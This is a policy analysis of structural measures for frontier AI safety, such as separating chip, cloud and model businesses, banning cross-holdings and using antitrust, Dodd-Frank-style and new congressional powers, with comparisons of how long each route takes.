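| Chips from cloud | AI Now | Control of scarce processors by a company that also competes for customers |
| Cloud from a platform's other businesses | Open Markets Institute | Platforms' power over businesses and public debate |

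Narechania and Sitaraman are less sure about the second split. If designing chips and running a cloud together makes the service better, they would let one company do both but keep it separate from models and applications. Their main proposal would leave Nvidia's chip business alone but greatly affect Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services and train models. Whether the proposal applied to SpaceX would depend on whether a company that trains models in its own data centres counts as a cloud business.

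### What separation would mean for catastrophic risk

These proposals mainly aim to improve competition, make the economy more resilient and strengthen democracy. Narechania and Sitaraman worry about high prices, cloud companies that favour their own products, dependence on a single supplier and the political influence of a few rich firms. They call structural measures an "essential complement" to rules on conduct. In one of their examples, a biased facial recognition program dominates the market because it belongs to an integrated company that has driven out its competitors. With more competition, the police might be able to choose a better program, though Narechania and Sitaraman add that competition may not cure the bias.

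This reasoning does not apply well to catastrophic risk. A police force can stop buying a bad program, but the victims of an escaped model may never have been customers. Separation could also increase the danger from racing. It should help new developers obtain processors, and in most of the race models, developers take less care as their number grows. An independent Google DeepMind would also lose a parent that earns most of its money elsewhere, and might have to release products sooner to pay its bills.

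Separation would, however, make cloud companies more trustworthy monitors, and it would reduce concentrated control because no company would be in charge of processors, models and applications together. Whether total risk fell would depend on how much a regulator used the cloud companies' reports. If nobody acted on them, separation might affect safety mainly by adding competitors to the AI race.

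One objection to separation is that companies gain from designing chips, data centres and models together. Google, for example, develops processors with Broadcom and adapts its models to them. But separate companies can also cooperate closely. Anthropic uses processors designed by Google and Amazon without belonging to either, and a long contract can reward both sides for adapting their designs. Google and Amazon also hold large stakes in Anthropic, however, so this is imperfect evidence that such cooperation would survive complete separation. Losing some efficiency may benefit safety if it slows the training of more dangerous models, but it would also make safety research more expensive.

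A ban on cross-holdings could cut off money that pays for safety work. Two suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia, provided up to $80 billion of the $110 billion in funding that OpenAI announced in February 2026. Anthropic relied less on suppliers when it raised $107.3 billion in November. Technology companies provided $26 billion of that, and ordinary investors provided the rest. A well-known developer can apparently find other investors that a newer one might not be able to find.

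Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research computing on safety during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If that week was typical and Anthropic cut all its research by the same proportion, a $1 billion reduction in research spending would remove $60 million from safety and $940 million from everything else. That could make AI safer or more dangerous. Anthropic argues that it has to build more powerful AI to learn how to make AI safe, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* If so, the $940 million matters for safety too.

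Separation might also put model weights in more places that a thief could attack. This objection is strongest for Google, which can now keep its best models in its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic already store and run models on other companies' machines. OpenAI has agreements with Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, and the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights made it easier to add others. Competition authorities dislike exclusive contracts, but keeping weights in one well-defended cloud may be safer than spreading them across five. A conduct rule could set a security standard for every data centre that holds frontier models, whoever owns it.

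How hard it would be to divide the companies depends on what they would have to give up. Separating Google's cloud from Google DeepMind would raise the same kind of engineering problems that helped Google keep its advertising exchange. Selling shares in Anthropic would require no engineering, but there are many to sell. Amazon's stake alone was worth about $159 billion at the offer price, nearly twice what Anthropic raised from the public in the largest share offering on record. Amazon would need years to sell its stake without depressing the price, but it could instead give the shares to its own shareholders, as AT&T did with shares in its local telephone companies.

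Either method could have the unwanted side effect of giving investors more votes. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are non-voting while they hold them but become ordinary voting shares when sold, according to thezvi. A forced sale would therefore move shares from cloud companies with a conflict of interest to new investors who could vote and might care more about the next quarter's profits. The founders could outvote these investors for now. A legislature could remove the conflict without strengthening investors by requiring the shares to stay non-voting after the sale.

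## Who could order a structural measure for safety, and how long it would take

No American authority has a general power to break up a frontier developer, or separate it from its cloud company, on the grounds that its models are dangerous. The Justice Department and the FTC can seek structural remedies, but only to protect competition. The state testing laws protect the public but give nobody power over ownership. Congress could authorize structural remedies for safety, and it has done something similar for banks and nuclear materials. But such a law would take time to pass and more time to carry out.

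### Why antitrust law is a poor safety power

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a merger or share purchase whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Suppose a chip company wants to buy Cedar and move Cedar's model weights to a data centre with very poor security. The Justice Department could sue if the merged company might cut off chips to Alder and Birch. Otherwise it would have no antitrust case, even if the weights would be easy to steal.

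Antitrust law also impedes measures that would reduce the number of developers. If Alder and Birch wanted to merge to stop racing, they would have to argue that less competition is safer. The Supreme Court rejected much the same argument from the engineers in 1978. It had held in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) that wider social or economic benefits do not justify a merger that substantially lessens competition. Antitrust law can therefore push the industry only towards more independent companies, which most of the race models predict would make it less safe.

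Breaking up an existing company is harder than blocking a merger. According to Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026), a plaintiff under the Sherman Act typically has to establish that the firm has market power, that its conduct has harmed competition or probably will, and that the harm outweighs any benefit to competition. Danger to the public is not one of these requirements. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each had a third of the market, probably none would count as a monopolist, because courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of its market. Even a monopolist could avoid a breakup under the *Microsoft* test if it owed much of its position to lawful success.

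Safety can enter an antitrust case indirectly, as part of a product's quality. If hospitals choose between Alder and Birch partly on how often their models make mistakes, a merger between them would weaken the pressure on both to improve. The government could treat that as harm to competition. But this would cover only the kinds of safety that customers pay for.

### What antitrust law can still do

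The agencies can challenge a partial purchase as well as a full merger, as they did with du Pont's 23 percent stake in General Motors. An exception protects shares bought solely for investment and not used to reduce competition. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, which would help them claim that exception, but their supply contracts and access to Anthropic's commercial information would weaken the claim.

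Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, unless the companies are small or compete very little. The government doesn't have to prove that the overlap caused harm. In 2009 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board while the FTC was investigating the two companies' shared directors. The agencies think the ban also applies when a company puts different representatives on two competitors' boards, so they could object if Amazon named one person to OpenAI's board and another to Anthropic's.

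Removing a director who sits on the boards of two rivals is a quick structural measure because a director can resign in a day. It removes one way rivals might learn each other's plans, but it does not change shareholdings or supply contracts. The position of board observers, who attend meetings without voting, is less clear. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, when regulators were already examining the partnership.

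### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC is investigating AI safety incidents, but apparently as a matter of consumer protection. The inquiry began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026) reported on it at the end of September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, the commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

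The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The commission wants records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and it intends to question senior executives under oath. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the commission will reportedly send demands to other AI companies later. Much of this comes from an unnamed source, although a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas.

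The commission can sue a company over deceptive or unfair practices. A developer might have deceived customers if it advertised safeguards that it did not use. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. That test may be hard to apply when the victim of a break-in had no dealings with the developer.

If the FTC wins or settles, it will probably get an order about conduct. Such an order can still make a company give up an asset. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. An AI developer under a similar order would lose one model but keep the same owners, staff and data centres. Nothing reported so far suggests that the commission wants to change who owns OpenAI or Anthropic.

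### Laws that allow structural change on other grounds

The president has a narrow power over ownership. Under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, he can block or undo a foreign company's purchase of an American business if it threatens national security. The Chinese company Kunlun sold the dating app Grindr in 2020 after a government committee raised such concerns. The law might apply to a foreign investor in OpenAI such as SoftBank, but it cannot apply to Microsoft's stake because Microsoft is an American company.

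A president who tried to go further without Congress would probably lose in court. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that he had no authority to do so.

Congress could pass a new law. Four existing or past laws, none of which applies to AI, show how it might design the powers.

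| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 121 | A grave threat to financial stability | Federal Reserve Board, with two-thirds of a council of regulators | A hearing; a forced sale only if milder measures are inadequate |
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 165(d) | Repeated failure to write a credible plan for the company's own collapse | Federal Reserve Board and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, jointly | Chances to correct the plan; up to two years under milder limits |
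| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | None; it covered all fissile material | Congress, then a five-member civilian commission | Compensation; oversight by a joint committee of Congress |
| UK Enterprise Act 2002 | A feature of a market that harms competition | A panel independent of the officials who opened the case | Consultation; proportionality; appeal to a tribunal |

#### A grave threat

Section 121 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, covers bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets and other financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises. If the Federal Reserve Board decides that one of them poses a "grave threat" to US financial stability, and two-thirds of the Financial Stability Oversight Council agree, the board must act. It can stop the company from merging, restrict its products, end some of its activities or set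 conditions on them. It can make the company sell assets only if all of those measures are inadequate.

The deadlines allow about four months from the first notice to a final order. The company has 30 days to ask for a hearing, the board must hold it within another 30 days, and a decision must follow within 60 days of the hearing. But the board has never used this power, so nobody knows how long a sale or the lawsuits would take.

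The council's experience with a related power suggests that a structural measure could take a long time. A nonbank company comes under section 121 only after the council has designated it as important to the financial system. In 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation of the insurer MetLife, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. General Electric's finance company escaped its designation the same year by selling most of its business. The threat of stricter supervision may therefore change a company's structure without a breakup order, although General Electric had other reasons to sell.

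An AI law with the same trigger would require officials to predict a catastrophe that has never happened. Banks have failed many times, so regulators have some evidence of how one failure spreads to others. For AI, two competent panels could disagree about whether the same developer poses a grave threat.

#### A failed plan

Section 165(d) avoids some of this difficulty because regulators can examine what triggers it. A large bank must file a plan, often called a living will, that explains how it could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. If two regulators jointly find the plan inadequate, they can require a better one. If the bank does not produce it, they can restrict its growth or activities. If it still has not done so after two more years, they can order it to sell assets or operations.

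In April 2016 the regulators rejected the plans of five large banks. Four corrected the faults, but Wells Fargo did not, and that December the regulators barred it from setting up new international banking entities or buying nonbank subsidiaries. They lifted the limits in April 2017, after the bank submitted an acceptable plan. The dispute lasted a year and never came close to a forced sale.

A similar AI law might require Alder to show how it would shut down an escaped model without cutting off the hospitals that use its other models. If the plan was inadequate, a regulator could freeze Alder's computing power until it wrote a better one. A sale would make sense only if Alder's structure made the plan inadequate, for example because nobody could shut down the model without also shutting down a cloud company's other services. Selling a business would not help if the engineers simply did not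 know how to stop the model.

#### Ownership by the state

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) in the United States. The new Atomic Energy Commission also owned nearly all the plants that produced it. The government did not have to show that a private owner had been careless. Congress allowed private reactors in 1954 and private ownership of their fuel in 1964, so mandatory government ownership of the material lasted 18 years.

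The government could take this step easily because it had built the industry during the war. Frontier AI already has private owners, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.1 trillion at the price of its share offering. Nuclear material is also hard to make and impossible to copy. Model weights can be copied, so even if the government owned Alder's, a thief with a copy would still have a working model.

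#### A market that doesn't work

UK authorities can use a market investigation to break up a company that has done nothing illegal. One group of officials refers a market for investigation, and an independent panel studies it and decides on remedies. The trigger is harm to competition and would have to change for AI safety, but the procedure could stay much the same.

The best-known example is BAA, which owned seven British airports, including Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted. The Office of Fair Trading referred the market to the Competition Commission in March 2007. Two years later the Commission found that airports with the same owner did not compete, and ordered BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two largest Scottish airports. BAA sold Gatwick in 2009 but resisted the other two sales.

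A tribunal cancelled the decision because one panel member had ties to a pension fund connected with Manchester Airport, a possible buyer. The Court of Appeal restored it in 2010. BAA sold Edinburgh in 2012 and sold Stansted to the owner of Manchester Airport in February 2013. The whole process took almost six years, even though each airport was already a separate operation with its own runways and staff.

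### European rules on the order of remedies

European Union law also requires regulators to consider milder remedies before structural ones. Under Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003, when the European Commission finds a violation of EU antitrust law, it may impose a structural remedy only if no conduct remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. The preamble adds that changing a structure older than the violation is proportionate only where that structure creates a substantial risk of lasting or repeated violations.

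The Commission rarely uses this power. In 2016 it ordered the Austrian recycling company ARA to sell part of its collection network, because rivals could not operate without that part. ARA had cooperated and accepted the order.

Article 18 of the Digital Markets Act lets the Commission investigate a gatekeeper for systematic non-compliance if the gatekeeper has received at least three non-compliance decisions in eight years. If the gatekeeper has also kept or strengthened its position, the Commission can impose any conduct or structural remedy that is proportionate and necessary. It can also temporarily ban the gatekeeper from certain acquisitions, which stops the problem from growing while the Commission decides on a stronger remedy.

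This can take years. The Commission's first two non-compliance decisions, against Apple and Meta in April 2025, came 13 months after it opened the cases. Three such cases in a row would take 39 months, and the systematic investigation, with its 12-month target, would bring the total to 51. The Commission could save time by running the cases in parallel.

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of this last step. The Commission can fine a frontier developer or restrict, withdraw or recall its model, but it cannot make the developer sell a business or make a shareholder sell its stake. A legislature could add a rule like Article 18, but waiting for repeated violations is much riskier in safety law. Rivals lose money each time a gatekeeper favours its own app store, whereas a frontier developer might cause irreversible harm the first time it ignores its safeguards.

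### What American bills propose

Most federal proposals for frontier AI contain only conduct rules. The draft Great American AI Act closely follows the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In September 2026 senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors, as Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports. They also considered letting the government block a model's release, subject to federal court review. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would temporarily ban AI that improves itself without human input and place independent auditors inside every frontier developer, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

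The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate, would mainly require testing. A developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data or weights on request. A developer that released a model without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no minimum test result, so a developer that took part could release its model even if the results were very bad.

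That bill mentions structural change only as a subject for study. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, officials would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of these proposals.

Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence goes further in its penalties. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a company that broke the ban or the temporary pause on advanced AI could face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as dissolving the company and permanently ending its business. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the government could also seize assets connected with the violation. Dissolving Alder would leave one fewer developer, but its engineers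 could take what they know to Birch or Cedar.

#### Two proposals for separation

Sanders's other Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require separation even if a company had committed no violation. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI, including AI data centres, chips, large models and advanced robots. The FTC would have to make each of them leave all non-AI business within 90 days. Companies with a non-AI business would also be barred from owning part of a covered company, so Amazon would have to give up its shares in Anthropic. Read literally, this ban might cover ordinary investment funds too.

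The company would then give half its shares to a public fund. The fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit.

This would make one public body the largest owner of every leading developer. In the earlier example, if Alder released its model early while Birch waited, the fund would gain $1 billion on its half of Alder and lose $3 billion on its half of Birch, so it would be better off if both waited. But the bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in a way that coordinates competitors, so it could not use its votes to arrange this. Its directors could still argue for caution at each company separately.

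Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal divides the industry at a different point, by letting a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from her office, describes a federal charter that every AI company would need to do business in the country. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), and all companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. The charter would also ban cross-holdings and shared executives or directors, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

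The two proposals would treat Amazon differently. Jayapal confirmed that Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Sanders's bill would probably let Amazon's AI data centres and its Nova models stay together, but in a new company separate from Amazon's retail business. Jayapal's split would therefore do more to make cloud companies independent monitors of developers, while Sanders's would do more to stop companies with power in other industries from controlling AI.

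Jayapal's plan is a framework without bill text and doesn't define an "AI company". Sanders's definitions are detailed, but 90 days seems far too short to divide a company like Google. AT&T had 18 months to prepare its local telephone companies for separation, and they already ran separate networks.

#### The chances of passage

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, taking at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so even united Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

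Conduct rules look more likely to attract those votes. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to strengthen incident reporting and add audits of AI that helps build its successors. Lau and colleagues write that her Republican co-author has not yet accepted the changes. A bipartisan separation bill has already failed. Jayapal introduced it in 2021 to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but the full House never voted on it.

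### How long each route takes

These cases are not a representative sample, but they show how much the routes differ.

| Route | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a merger | Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm | 17 months from announcement to withdrawal, including 2 after the FTC sued |
| Interim conduct order | European Commission's order to the chip company Broadcom, 2019 | Under 4 months from the opening of the case |
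| Conduct order after trials | Google search | 4 years and 10 months from lawsuit to remedies ruling, then 5 months until the remedies took effect, with appeals continuing |
| Contested divestiture | BAA's airports | 5 years and 11 months from referral to the last sale |
| Divestiture by settlement | AT&T | 9 years and 1 month from lawsuit to breakup |
| Statute that orders a sale | TikTok | 7 weeks from bill to law, then 21 months to the sale |

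Conduct orders can be slow. The one against Google took almost as long as the sale of BAA's airports, because proving the violation took most of the time. The Broadcom order was fast because the Commission told the company to stop enforcing some contract terms before deciding the case. The Commission could risk acting early because contract terms are easy to restore.

The TikTok case shows that Congress can order a sale quickly, but that enforcement can be delayed. In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. The sale closed only in January 2026, more than five years after he first ordered one in August 2020, during his earlier term. The law had unusually broad support because it concerned a foreign adversary, which a law against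 Amazon or Google would not.

AI is advancing very fast compared with these times. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR measured how long people took to complete software and research tasks, then used those times to estimate the length of task at which models succeed half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months since 2024. At the faster rate, models that start at one-hour tasks would reach eight-hour tasks after a year and 64-hour tasks after two. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, and success on tidy test problems may exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work.

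The government sued Google over search in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the remedies stage, the judge had to decide what to do for AI companies that the original complaint hardly mentioned. In Gan's model, the dangerous period lasts 18 months when three labs are racing, so a breakup that began on its first day and took as long as BAA's would finish more than four years after the period ended.

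However, ownership changes more slowly than the models do. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and has invested in Anthropic since 2023. A remedy that took five years would come after today's models were obsolete, but it could still separate developers from the companies that still owned them. Slow remedies are less suited to races between developers, because a few months can decide which company leads.

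#### Preventing a merger instead of undoing one

One way to deal with slow enforcement is to act before companies combine. American law requires the parties to most large mergers to notify the agencies and wait, usually for 30 days, or longer if the agencies ask for more documents. The companies stay separate in the meantime, so a long review doesn't make the problem worse. Nvidia and Arm, for example, never combined. By contrast, the FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued to undo the purchase in 2020 and lost in 2025, after the company had owned Instagram for 13 years.

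Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is the clearest current opportunity of this kind. The deal has not closed, so the Justice Department could still try to block it. The department would need evidence of harm to competition, such as a risk that Nvidia might make the site work badly with rival chips. Concern that one company would control too much of the AI supply chain would not be enough by itself.

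Merger control also misses much of the industry's existing structure. Google built its own data centres, so there was no merger to review, and no authority can block a merger that took place years ago. Minority stakes, supply contracts and deals like Nvidia's with Groq often fall outside review too.

A safety law could close part of that gap with a modest burden. New York and Illinois will already make private developers name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. A federal law could require investors to report such a stake before they buy it and give a regulator 60 days to object on safety grounds. The regulator would still need a clear standard for objecting, and the government could use the power to approve investments to punish companies it disliked. Requiring two-thirds of a council to agree, as Dodd-Frank does, is one way to make that abuse harder.
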